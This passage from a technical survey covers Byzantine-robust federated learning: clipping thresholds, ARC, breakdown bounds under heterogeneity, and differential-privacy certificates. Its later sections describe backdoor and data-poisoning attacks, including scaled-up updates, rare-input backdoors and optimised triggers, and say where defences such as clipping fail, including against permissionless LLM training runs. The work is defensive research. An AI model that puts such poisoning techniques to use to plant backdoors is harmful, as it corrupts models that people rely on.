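| Drop the b most distant neighbours | μ₂ > 8b | 1/9 |

Clipping can reach the best possible limit if the worker knows which other workers are honest. Whether a practical rule can do so is an open question. The analysis by He and colleagues required far better connections than the table shows, and on large sparse networks the difference is orders of magnitude.

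Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits the weakest connection in a network by pushing its two sides apart. On MNIST with a sparse network, this attack damaged He and colleagues' rule and the rule that drops distant neighbours more than earlier attacks did, but the practical clipping rule held up well.

Even the better rules need a dense network. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantees depend on where the adversarial workers are in the network. If there are b of them, the network must be at least 2b-connected, meaning that it stays connected after any 2b − 1 workers drop out, which is a serious restriction for large networks. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) combines clipping around each worker's own model with randomly dropping links. On MNIST, a version of this method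 beat the trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points under attacks designed to avoid detection.

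## Clipping before robust aggregation: fixed and adaptive thresholds

Centred clipping is itself an aggregation rule, used in place of the average. A server can also clip the workers' vectors by length and then pass them to a separate robust rule, such as a trimmed mean. Researchers did this in several experiments on robust training in the early 2020s but did not explain why it helped. Explaining this requires measures of how robust a rule is and how much the honest workers differ.

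### Measuring the robustness of a rule

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f workers,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − m‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − m‖² over the workers i in S)

where m is the mean of the group's vectors. The right-hand average is the group's spread. Whichever n − f workers turn out to be honest, the rule's squared error has to be at most κ times their spread. The condition covers every possible group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. A smaller κ means a more robust rule.

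No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, with n = 11 and f = 1, suppose ten workers send 0 and one sends 1. If the ten are honest, their spread is zero, so the rule must return 0. It must also return 0 if the worker that sent 1 is honest and one of the others is adversarial, because its inputs are the same. In that case the honest mean is 0.1, the spread is 0.09, and the squared error is 0.01. So κ is at least 0.01/0.09 = 1/9, which equals f/(n − 2f).

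The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit as long as the adversarial share stays clearly below one half. For Krum and the two medians, κ stays around 1 however few adversaries there are, which is consistent with the errors they make in training without any adversary. *Fixing by Mixing* corrects this with nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of itself and its n − f − 1 closest neighbours. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 and f = 1, the first four all become 2.5 and the last becomes 27.25, so the median equals the honest mean exactly. After mixing, κ is of the order of f/(n − 2f) for all these rules, but the proven constants are loose. For 11 workers and one adversary, the bound on κ is about 1.8, which is 16 times the limit of 1/9.

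### Measuring how much honest workers differ

Many analyses assume that the typical distance between honest workers' gradients is at most a fixed ζ, whatever the parameters are. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression. For example, suppose one worker has the loss ½x² and another has a loss that doesn't depend on x. Their gradients are x and 0, so the mean squared distance from the average gradient is x²/4, which has no upper bound.

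They use a looser condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. If gᵢ is honest worker i's exact gradient and g is the average of these gradients, then at every point

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

G limits the spread that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast the spread grows with the length of the average gradient. In the example, g = x/2, so the spread equals ‖g‖² and the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

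### The breakdown point under heterogeneity

Without heterogeneity, robust training is possible as long as fewer than half of the workers are adversarial. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that under (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity the breakdown point falls to 1/(2 + B²). Below it, no method can guarantee a squared gradient length smaller than

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

With 11 workers and B = 1, the limits are:

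| Adversarial workers | Share | Smallest gradient length any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.18·G |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32·G |
| 3 | 27% | 0.61·G |
| 4 | 36% | none |

An example with three workers shows why one third of the workers being adversarial is too many when B = 1. Worker 1's loss is lowest at x = 0, worker 2's is lowest at x = 10, and worker 3's does not depend on x. One of the first two is adversarial, but the server can't tell which. The honest optimum is 0 if worker 2 is adversarial and 10 if worker 1 is. Any answer is therefore off by at least 5 in one of the two cases, and replacing 10 with a larger number makes the error arbitrarily large. In general, f honest workers have losses that strongly favor one point, f adversaries imitate losses that strongly favor a distant point, and the other n − 2f workers are honest and have nearly flat losses. The gradients of the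 n − f honest workers then have a spread of (n − 2f)/f times the squared length of their average. The condition allows this when B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently when f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

This helps explain why robust training often fails well before half of the workers are adversarial. *Robust Distributed Learning* tested logistic regression on MNIST, with each of ten honest workers holding images of a single digit. All the robust rules, even with nearest neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were adversarial. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2.

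The paper also proves a matching upper bound. Gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule converges if κB² < 1, and its average squared gradient length approaches κG²/(1 − κB²). With the smallest possible κ, this condition becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²). For rules with a larger κ, the guarantee stops holding at a smaller f/n.

In practice, nobody knows B in advance. For convex losses, the paper shows that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the largest curvature of any worker's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L/μ = 10, this gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point of 1/21, or less than 5%. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, argue that such constants can be far too pessimistic. They study regression in which each client draws new data in every round, and derive the heterogeneity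 from the data instead of assuming a bound on it. For linear regression, the quantity corresponding to B² shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so with enough data per round, any adversarial share below one half is tolerable. But their analysis assumes that every client's inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance. This makes all the clients' losses equally curved, which rules out the indifferent worker in the example above.

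### Why a fixed threshold breaks the definition

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, prove that no fixed threshold preserves (f, κ)-robustness, using a counterexample of the following kind. Suppose the server clips at C = 2 before it applies a robust rule, and ten of eleven workers are honest and send the same vector, (6, 8), which has length 10. Their spread is zero, so the definition requires the result to be exactly (6, 8). Clipping shortens all ten vectors to (1.2, 1.6). These also have no spread, so the robust rule returns (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 64, which is greater than κ times zero for any κ.

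Training with a fixed threshold may still converge, because the definition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the example, the server steps in exactly the right direction but only a fifth as far, so training would reach the same place later, as with clipped exact gradients. Clipping does real harm when honest vectors differ, because it can then change the direction of their average or reduce it to zero, as it did for the two hospitals with opposite data.

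The experimental evidence is mixed. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with ten honest workers and three adversaries, using nearest neighbour mixing and a trimmed mean. They sorted the images by digit and split them equally among the honest workers, so each held almost only one digit. Clipping with C = 2 protected training against sign-flipping, in which adversaries send the negative of the honest average. With the same threshold, training collapsed under label-flipping, in which adversaries compute gradients on wrongly labelled images. Their explanation is that attacks can make the honest gradients grow, so a threshold that was suitable earlier starts to clip them heavily.

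Other experiments with 15 workers compared fixed thresholds C of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. With strongly uneven data and three adversaries, C = 2 was the best of these, but adding a fourth adversary brought the model's accuracy at that threshold below 50%. When each worker held almost only one digit, C = 20 did better than C = 2. A server can't tune the threshold to these conditions, since it doesn't see the workers' data or know which attack to expect.

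### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah and colleagues propose ARC (adaptive robust clipping), which sets the threshold anew in each round:

1. Sort the n vectors by length.
2. Compute k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
3. Set C to the length of the (k + 1)-th longest vector and clip every vector to C.
4. Apply the robust rule to the results.

For n = 11 and f = 1, 2 × (1/11) × 10 is about 1.8, so k = 1 and ARC shortens the longest vector to the length of the second longest. Suppose the ten honest vectors have lengths 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 1.9. If the adversary sends a vector of length 500, ARC cuts it to 1.9 and leaves the honest vectors unchanged. If the adversary sends a vector of length 1, ARC cuts the longest honest vector from 1.9 to 1.8.

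For n = 13 and f = 3, the formula gives about 4.6, so k = 4 and C is the fifth-largest length. With the same honest vectors and three adversarial ones of length 500, C is 1.8. If the adversaries send very short vectors, C is 1.5 and ARC shortens four honest vectors.

If the original rule is (f, κ)-robust, the rule with ARC is (f, κ + 2f/(n − 2f))-robust. The added term, which is 0.22 for 11 workers with one adversary and 0.86 for 13 workers with three, comes from the honest vectors that ARC shortens. Allouah and colleagues prove that clipping moves the honest mean by a squared distance of at most the honest spread times the ratio of shortened to untouched honest vectors. ARC shortens at most k vectors, which keeps this ratio below 2f/(n − 2f). It also always leaves some honest vectors untouched, so if all the honest vectors are identical, the threshold can't be below their length and the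 counterexample to fixed clipping no longer applies.

ARC also guarantees that the combined result is never longer than the longest honest vector, provided the robust rule's output is never longer than its longest input. The threshold is the length of the (k + 1)-th longest vector, and k + 1 is greater than f, so at least one honest vector is at least as long as the threshold. Robust rules alone don't guarantee this. If two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0) and an adversary sends (1, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), with length 1.41, although both honest vectors have length 1. With ARC, k = 1, so the adversary's vector shrinks to (0.71, 0.71), and so does the median. If a rule can produce an output longer than its longest input, the server can clip the output as well.

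### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Allouah and colleagues tested ARC on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest workers and one adversary, applying nearest neighbour mixing before each rule. They ran five attacks, including sign-flipping, label-flipping and "A Little Is Enough". In two of them, the adversary searched at every step for the strength that pushed the result furthest from the honest average. The table gives each method's highest accuracy during training, in per cent, under the attack that made this figure lowest. The data are more unevenly divided in the two right-hand columns.

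| Rule | Uneven data, no clipping | Uneven data, ARC | Very uneven data, no clipping | Very uneven data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

Training without an adversary reached 76.5% on the uneven data and 70% on the very uneven data. ARC therefore recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy lost to a single adversary among 17 workers. The figures are the highest accuracy in each run, so they don't show whether a model kept that accuracy until the end.

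On MNIST with ten honest workers, ARC helped more in harder settings. When each worker held almost only one digit, a single adversary reduced the accuracy of the trimmed mean and the geometric median to about 15%, while both stayed above 85% with ARC. With three adversaries, the trimmed mean with ARC still reached about 70%. When the digits were more evenly spread, ARC made little difference with up to three adversaries. With seven adversaries, accuracy was below 40% without ARC and above 80% with it.

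### Does ARC have no downside?

ARC can weaken the original rule's convergence guarantee by a constant factor, although Allouah and colleagues conclude that there is "no downside to incorporating ARC" because it keeps that guarantee in the worst case. The convergence proof requires κB² < 1, and ARC can increase κ up to threefold. For a rule with the smallest possible κ and B = 1, the proof covers adversarial shares below 1/3 without ARC and below 1/5 with it. This difference may lie only in the proof, and ARC did at least as well as no clipping in the reported experiments.

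ARC can also provably beat the lower bound if the honest gradients are short at the start of training. The lower bound grows without limit near the breakdown point, while ARC limits how far adversaries can push the model in each step, so the honest gradients stay bounded. However, the guarantee is weak. Suppose no honest gradient is longer than ζ₀ at the start. At B = 1 and an adversarial share just below 1/3, the theorem bounds the squared gradient length by about 213(G² + ρ²), where ρ is at least ζ₀. The untrained model already meets this bound, since its squared gradient length is at most ζ₀². The theorem therefore shows that adversaries can't drive the model arbitrarily far off, but it doesn't explain why models trained with ARC become accurate.

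The experiments support the idea that the starting point matters. Allouah and colleagues multiplied the usual starting parameters by 1 to 5 and trained on MNIST with one adversary. When each worker held images of almost only one digit, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 percentage points at a factor of 1. The benefit shrank as the factor grew, and at 5 accuracy was only about 10%, the level of guessing, with or without ARC. Training without adversaries also failed at 5, so the bad starting point seems to be the cause.

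ARC can make the trained model worse even when nobody attacks. Suppose eleven honest hospitals train a single number x. Patient values average −1 at ten hospitals and 10 at the eleventh, so the best shared value is 0. The server guards against one adversary, so ARC clips only the largest gradient (k = 1). This shortens the eleventh hospital's gradient to the length of the others, and even plain averaging then moves x to −1, as if that hospital had no patients. A trimmed mean that guards against one adversary settles at the same point without ARC. The error comes from guarding against an adversary at all, because an honest hospital with unusual patients looks like an adversary to the server.

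The server also has to set f, the number of adversaries to expect, correctly. If it sets f = 1 but two of eleven workers send vectors of length 500, ARC's threshold is the length of the second-longest vector, which is 500, so ARC clips nothing. The robust rule then receives two adversarial vectors at full length when it is set to tolerate only one.

The evidence also comes from small tasks. The largest network in the comparison with unclipped rules had 1.3 million parameters, and there were at most 19 workers. None of the attacks exploited the way ARC chooses its threshold, and one that did might weaken it. Centred clipping seemed robust until Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack around its reference point.

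### When adversaries form a majority in one round

ARC's guarantees don't hold in rounds where most of the sampled workers are adversarial. If 5 of 20 workers are adversarial and the server draws four at random each round, at least three of the four are adversarial in about 3% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the probability that this happens at least once is 96%.

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that clips changes in gradients, which *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* also presents. The server keeps an estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, it samples a few workers, and each computes the gradient on the same small batch at the old and the new parameters and sends the difference. The server clips these differences,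 combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate. Occasionally it samples a larger group, which sends full gradients that replace the estimate. That group has to be large enough to guarantee an honest majority. If the robust rule tolerates up to 40% adversaries, the group needs 13 of the 20 workers, because even if it includes all five adversaries, they make up only 5/13, or 38%.

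The clipping threshold is proportional to the length of the model's last step. If the curvature of every example's loss is at most L, a step of length s changes an honest worker's gradient by at most L·s. A threshold of 2L·s therefore never shortens this difference unless the workers compress their messages. For L = 2 and a step of 0.05, honest differences are at most 0.1 long and the threshold is 0.2. Even a round with only adversaries then changes the estimate by at most 0.2, provided that the robust rule's output is no longer than its longest input. The possible harm shrinks as the steps get shorter, which would not happen with a fixed threshold.

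However, the theorem requires a smaller step size. In the same example, if large rounds occur with probability 0.2, the largest step it allows is at least 23 times shorter than ordinary gradient descent could take with the same curvature. The squared gradient length then falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds, down to a level set by data heterogeneity. In an experiment with logistic regression, sampling 20% of the workers still reached the solution with less total computation than using all of them.

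Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a version for other robust methods, in which the server clips each worker's difference from the server's previous estimate, then applies the robust rule to the results. This is centred clipping with a robust rule in place of the average and a radius that follows the step length. They give no proof for this version. On MNIST with 5 adversaries among 20 workers, none of the rules they tried withstood the majority attack without clipping.

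### Extreme gradients from honest workers

Robust rules are designed to handle a minority of bad vectors, but heavy-tailed noise can produce extreme gradients at every honest worker. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues found that robust rules with nearest neighbour mixing lost 7 to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 when the noise had heavy tails.

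In this method, each honest worker clips its own sampled gradient, adds it to its momentum and sends the momentum. The server applies nearest neighbour mixing and a robust rule, then moves the model a fixed distance in the resulting direction. Adversaries can skip the clipping, so it controls only the noise, and the robust rule handles the adversaries.

Tao and colleagues make the same assumption about heavy tails as Vatan Khah and colleagues, with a power α between 1 and 2. With high probability, the average gradient length then falls to the order of √(f/n)·ζ, the best possible level under heterogeneity. Apart from logarithmic factors, the part that vanishes with the number of steps T is of the order of

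((1/n + √(f/n))/T)^((α−1)/(3α−2))

For α = 2, the exponent is 1/4, so reducing this part tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. For α = 1.5, it takes 100,000 times as many. The threshold has to grow with T, as in other proofs for heavy-tailed noise.

They also analyse a version that clips the momentum instead of each gradient, and claim the same guarantee for it. The proof has a gap because it relies on a lemma that the norm of the momentum becomes small when each new gradient has a small weight. If every gradient is the same nonzero vector, the momentum approaches that vector instead of shrinking. The result for clipping each gradient does not depend on this lemma.

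In tests with ten workers, two of them adversarial, clipping each gradient helped under all five attacks. With the geometric median, it raised accuracy under sign-flipping from 72.5% to 87.5% on MNIST and from 18.6% to 21.7% on CIFAR-10. Under the other attacks on CIFAR-10, the gains were about 4 to 6 points. The baseline was the momentum method of *Fixing by Mixing*, which doesn't fix the length of its steps, so clipping may not account for the whole gain. Most tests used a network with one hidden layer, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed below 50%. The clipped versions also did better with ResNet-18. The threshold was fixed during each run, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

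## Clipping against backdoors and poisoned training data

The attacks described so far are meant to slow or stop learning. A backdoor attack instead leaves the model good at its main task and makes it misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an image classifier that labels some green cars as birds but still recognises other cars. Ordinary testing reveals a drop in overall accuracy but rarely a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know which inputs to try.

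An attacker who controls a worker can send a harmful update directly, and per-worker clipping limits this kind of attack. If the attacker controls only some of the data, they can mislabel examples so that honest machines compute harmful gradients from them. Per-example clipping limits these attacks.

### One large update or many small ones

Plain averaging dilutes a backdoor, because the server divides every update by the number of workers in the round. An attacker can cancel this by scaling up its update. This works best late in training, when honest updates are short, and a single round can be enough to install the backdoor.

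Clipping each update to a maximum length C limits how far one attacker can move the model in a round. With 30 updates per round and C = 3, one update can move the average by at most 0.1. If the backdoored model is at a distance of 5 from the current one, a single attacker needs at least 50 rounds to reach it. Meanwhile, the honest workers keep training, and their updates pull the model back wherever their data contradict the backdoor.

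Clipping limits an attacker much less if the attacker can take part in many rounds. An update shorter than the clipping threshold C passes through unchanged, and small updates in the same direction add up. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how strongly training on honest data moves the model the other way.

Sun and colleagues tested a case in which honest devices' updates pulled fairly strongly against the backdoor. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 people's devices taking part in each round. The attackers tried to make the network classify the sevens written by 30 chosen people, about 300 images, as ones. Honest devices could hold correctly labelled copies of the same images. The attackers knew the limit on update length and kept within it.

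With one attacker in every round (3.3% of all devices), a clipping limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2, so they were rarely clipped. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but adding a little Gaussian noise to the model helped. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to disrupt the attack, not to give a useful ε. The attack was also less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of the devices, and when the backdoor covered more people's handwriting.

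Other experiments from the same period gave less consistent results. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a clipping limit of 10 cut a backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without reducing ordinary accuracy. On next-word prediction with Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time under the same limit. In another word-prediction task, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that a backdoor still worked despite clipping and noise when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

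### Inputs that honest workers rarely see

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors on rare inputs, where honest clients have almost no data to correct the error. Their CIFAR-10 backdoor made the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks; the dataset contains planes, but none in that airline's colours. The other tasks used an unusual style of handwritten seven, people in certain traditional costumes, tweets about one film director and sentences about Athens. The experiments had 200 to 80,000 clients, with 10 to 100 taking part in each round.

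These backdoors succeeded when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were adversarial. Two kinds of attack got past the length limit. In one, the attacker controlled only its own training data. The server clipped the resulting updates, but clipping did not change their direction, so the backdoor built up over several rounds. In the other, the attacker controlled the whole update and kept it short enough to avoid clipping. With careful tuning, this second kind got past all five defences in the study, including Krum, the geometric median and weak noise. Attacking less often slowed the backdoor but did not prevent it if training ran long enough.

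Wang and colleagues' result differs from Sun and colleagues' largely because of the honest clients' data. When Wang and colleagues gave half of the rare examples, correctly labeled, to honest clients, the attack became weaker but still worked fairly well. When honest clients held 90% of them, it weakened further.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a short change to the model can be enough to plant a backdoor. If an attacker could fool a network by changing each of m inputs by a length of at most r, then, under certain conditions, some change to one layer's weights causes the same m errors on the unchanged inputs and leaves the answers on all the normal examples as they were. This change has length at most r√m/ρ, where ρ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. With r = 0.5, m = 100 and ρ = 10, the length is at most 0.5, so an attacker limited to 0.1 per round could make the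 change in five rounds. The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are examples, so it applies only to very wide networks.

Defences that stop these backdoors can harm honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled images of Southwest planes to ten honest clients, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Adding noise to the model weakened the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on Southwest planes more than on the rest of the test images.

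### A larger comparison

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares many attacks and defences under the same conditions. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and began after the model had converged. In the single-round attack, these clients took part once and scaled up their updates. In the repeated attacks, they trained on poisoned data whenever the server selected them, over 300 rounds. The table gives the percentage of targeted inputs on which the backdoor worked, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

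| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain average | CIFAR-10, clipping | Handwriting, plain average | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round, scaled up | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed pattern on the image | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Repeated, pattern split among attackers | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Repeated, rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Repeated, optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
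| Repeated, optimised pattern (IBA) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

Clipping stopped the single scaled-up update completely, but it had little effect on most of the repeated attacks. The attackers' share of 10% was also much larger than in the two earlier studies, so these figures come from a hard case.

In the last two rows, the attackers optimise the pattern against the current model. On CIFAR-10, such a pattern could fool the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any poisoned update. No limit on updates can remove that part of the attack's success, because it comes from a weakness in the honestly trained model.

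The other defences were not reliable either. Krum held the success rate of the repeated fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 to 5.1%, but the single-round attack succeeded 75.8% of the time against it, because the scaled-up updates lay close to one another. In training without an attack, clipping lowered accuracy only from 74.8% to 73.3%, whereas the coordinate-wise median lowered it to 54.1%. Dao and colleagues conclude that no robust aggregation rule they tested reliably stops the optimised patterns.

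### From privacy to a guarantee against poisoning

These experiments test only attacks that someone has already designed. Differential privacy can give a guarantee against every attack that changes a limited number of records, because it limits how much any one record can change the probability of any outcome, whatever the record contains.

We can extend the limit from one record to k records by changing them one at a time. Ignoring δ, each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one record, 20 for three and about 22,000 for ten. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that the δ term also grows, to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 0.13 for ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten records.

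Suppose training on clean data would produce a model that labels Southwest planes as trucks 1% of the time. With ε = 1, an attacker who adds one record can raise this to at most 2.7%, and one who adds three, to at most 20%. For five records the calculation gives 148%, which is no limit. With ε = 8, there is no limit even for one record. A useful guarantee against poisoning therefore needs a much smaller ε than many private training runs use.

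The meaning of k depends on the unit of privacy. Under example-level privacy, k is the number of poisoned examples, and the machines that clip and add noise must be honest. Under user-level privacy, k is the number of adversarial users, who may each poison any number of examples or send any update. In Xie and colleagues' algorithm, the server clips the updates, so an adversarial user cannot skip this step.

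Xie and colleagues certify a minimum for the attacker's expected loss, which measures how far the attack falls short of its goal. This minimum always rises as privacy gets stronger. They also certify that the model's prediction for a given input stays the same. Stronger privacy helps this second guarantee only up to a point, because heavy noise makes the model less confident in the right answer, and an attacker then needs fewer users to change it. In their experiments on images and tweets, the certificate also covered fewer adversarial users when the data was more heterogeneous.

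Multiplying by e^ε for every added or removed record overstates what an attacker can do. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead calculates how far k such records can shift the noisy gradient sums. It also points out that an earlier certificate wrongly ignored how sensitivity grows with the number of changed records. With C = 1, k added records can shift a sum by up to k, rather than 1.

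The paper's CIFAR-10 settings allow a rough estimate of the gain. They are C = 1, z = 3, an average batch of 128 from 50,000 images, and eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps. With these settings, according to the paper, each step behaves almost like a release on the whole dataset with a noise multiplier of z/q, about 1,170. The whole run then behaves like a single release with a multiplier of 1,170/√3,125, or about 21.

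Suppose that 10% of such runs would misclassify a certain image. Adding or removing k records moves the centre of the bell curve by at most k/21 standard deviations. Raising the 10% to 50% takes a shift of 1.28 standard deviations, so most runs still give the right answer after any 26 additions or removals. The calculation through ε guarantees this only up to k = 10, because the run has ε ≈ 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10% × e^(0.15k) exceeds 50% for larger k. Either way, the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes at most about one image in 2,000.

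The paper adds Gaussian noise to the test input to cover backdoors in which the attacker also alters that input, and combines the resulting guarantee with the one against poisoned training data. All these certificates apply to the answer that most training runs would give, so the owner has to train many models to find that answer and the size of its majority. The paper started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it assumes that nobody had poisoned the pretraining.

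### Certificates from clipping alone

Clipping can help guarantee robustness without added noise, although it gives no privacy that way. Robustness is a weaker requirement because the poisoned model only has to stay close enough to the clean one to give the same answers.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, compute a range for every parameter that contains all the values an attacker could produce. At each step, their method works as follows:

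1. Take the current range of each parameter, which is a single value at the start.
2. Calculate the smallest and largest gradient that each example could have anywhere within those ranges.
3. Add the largest effect that n poisoned examples could have on the batch.
4. Widen the ranges accordingly.

At the end, the method looks for the worst model within the ranges. If that model classifies an input correctly, no attack of the assumed size can change the answer. The guarantee applies to the one model the owner has trained, so the owner doesn't need to train many.

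Ordinary training is enough if an attacker can change each example only slightly. But if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the gradients of those examples are unbounded, and so are the ranges. Sosnin and colleagues therefore require per-example clipping.

The ranges can widen quickly. Suppose an attacker can replace two of the 100 examples in every batch, with C = 1 and a step size of 0.1. Each replacement changes an entry of the gradient sum by at most 2, so the two together change the average by at most 0.04 and the parameter by 0.004. After 1,000 steps this could add up to 4, far larger than most weights in a network. The true effect is usually smaller, partly because the method picks the worst examples separately for each parameter, and no single set of poisoned examples would be the worst for all of them. Such certificates are most useful for short training runs with large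 batches.

### Training runs open to anyone

Participants in open training runs over the internet may be dishonest. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an open run that trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval, and participants earned tokens for useful work. Validators scored participants by how much their updates lowered the loss on random training text, and the system averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants.

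Validators could evaluate only five participants per round, so scoring alone could not stop a participant with a good record from sending a single enormous update before its score fell. The system therefore divides each update by its own length before averaging, which gives all 15 updates the same influence. It then keeps only the sign of each entry of the average, so every parameter moves by the same amount. Without the division, one enormous update could have determined every sign.

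Dividing by the length also enlarges short updates, which clipping would leave unchanged. Lidin and colleagues expected this to do little harm because participants train on similar data, so their updates should have similar lengths. They report that the rule greatly reduced the effect of adversarial participants and did not affect convergence in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

The later Covenant-72B run instead scaled updates relative to their median length. If fewer than half of the participants are adversarial, they cannot push the median above the longest honest update. Lidin and colleagues also assigned each participant data to train on and penalised updates that lowered the loss more on other data than on the assigned data, which discourages participants from copying each other's work. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6%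 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. This suggests that rescaling did not prevent good training, but MMLU does not test resistance to backdoors.

Length limits work best against a single enormous update. An attacker who stayed among the 15 best-scoring participants would supply a fifteenth of every average, as in the repeated attacks that Dao and colleagues tested. The scoring might not catch this, because a backdoor that responds only to rare phrases hardly changes the loss on random text.

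In *Agora*, a gatekeeper service verifies the software package that each participant runs before admitting it to the training run. Each participant also holds only one of the model's seven stages, so none of them has the complete model.

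## Privacy and adversarial workers at the same time

Both protections start with clipping, but the noise added for privacy interferes with the robust rule. A robust rule can recognise a harmful vector only if the honest vectors resemble one another, and the noise makes them differ more.

Suppose 25 workers, five of them adversarial, train a model with 10,000 parameters. The honest gradients have length 1 and typically lie 0.1 from their mean. A robust rule with the smallest possible κ, here 5/15, returns a result within √(1/3) × 0.1 ≈ 0.06 of the honest mean. If the workers don't trust the server, each adds its own noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on each entry, the noise vector has length about 10. Honest vectors now typically lie about 10 from their mean, and the same rule only guarantees an error below about 5.8. The plain average of the 20 honest vectors would have an error of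 about 2.2.

Clipping at the server doesn't fix this. The threshold has to be at least 10 to leave the noisy honest vectors unchanged, which lets an adversarial worker send a vector ten times as long as an honest gradient.

### A batch that grows with the model

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, were the first to analyse this conflict theoretically. In their setting the server follows the protocol but may try to infer the workers' data, so every honest worker adds Gaussian noise to its own gradient. They ask when a robust rule still returns a vector that, on average, points roughly along the true gradient g. The known test compares the typical deviation of an honest vector with the length of g. With a batch of B examples per worker, the test becomes

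√(σ²/B + 8dC² ln(1.25/δ)/(ε²B²)) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

where d is the number of parameters and k depends on the rule, n and f. The second term under the root is the privacy noise, and it grows with d. Without privacy, only the first term remains.

Minimum diameter averaging averages the n − f vectors that lie closest together. Its k is (n − f)/(√8·f), or about 0.42 with 11 workers and five adversaries. Since ‖g‖ is at most C, the noise alone makes the left side at least √(8d ln(1.25/δ))/(εB). For a model with 69 parameters and δ = 10⁻⁶ this is 88/(εB), so even at ε = 1 each worker needs a batch of more than 200 to bring this down to 0.42.

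The required batch size grows with √d, where d is the number of model parameters. Guerraoui and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, which would need batches of more than 5,000 examples per worker. That figure leaves out the formula's constants, which raise it to about 17,000 with 10% adversaries, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Krum and the median need even larger batches, which grow with √(nd) for n workers.

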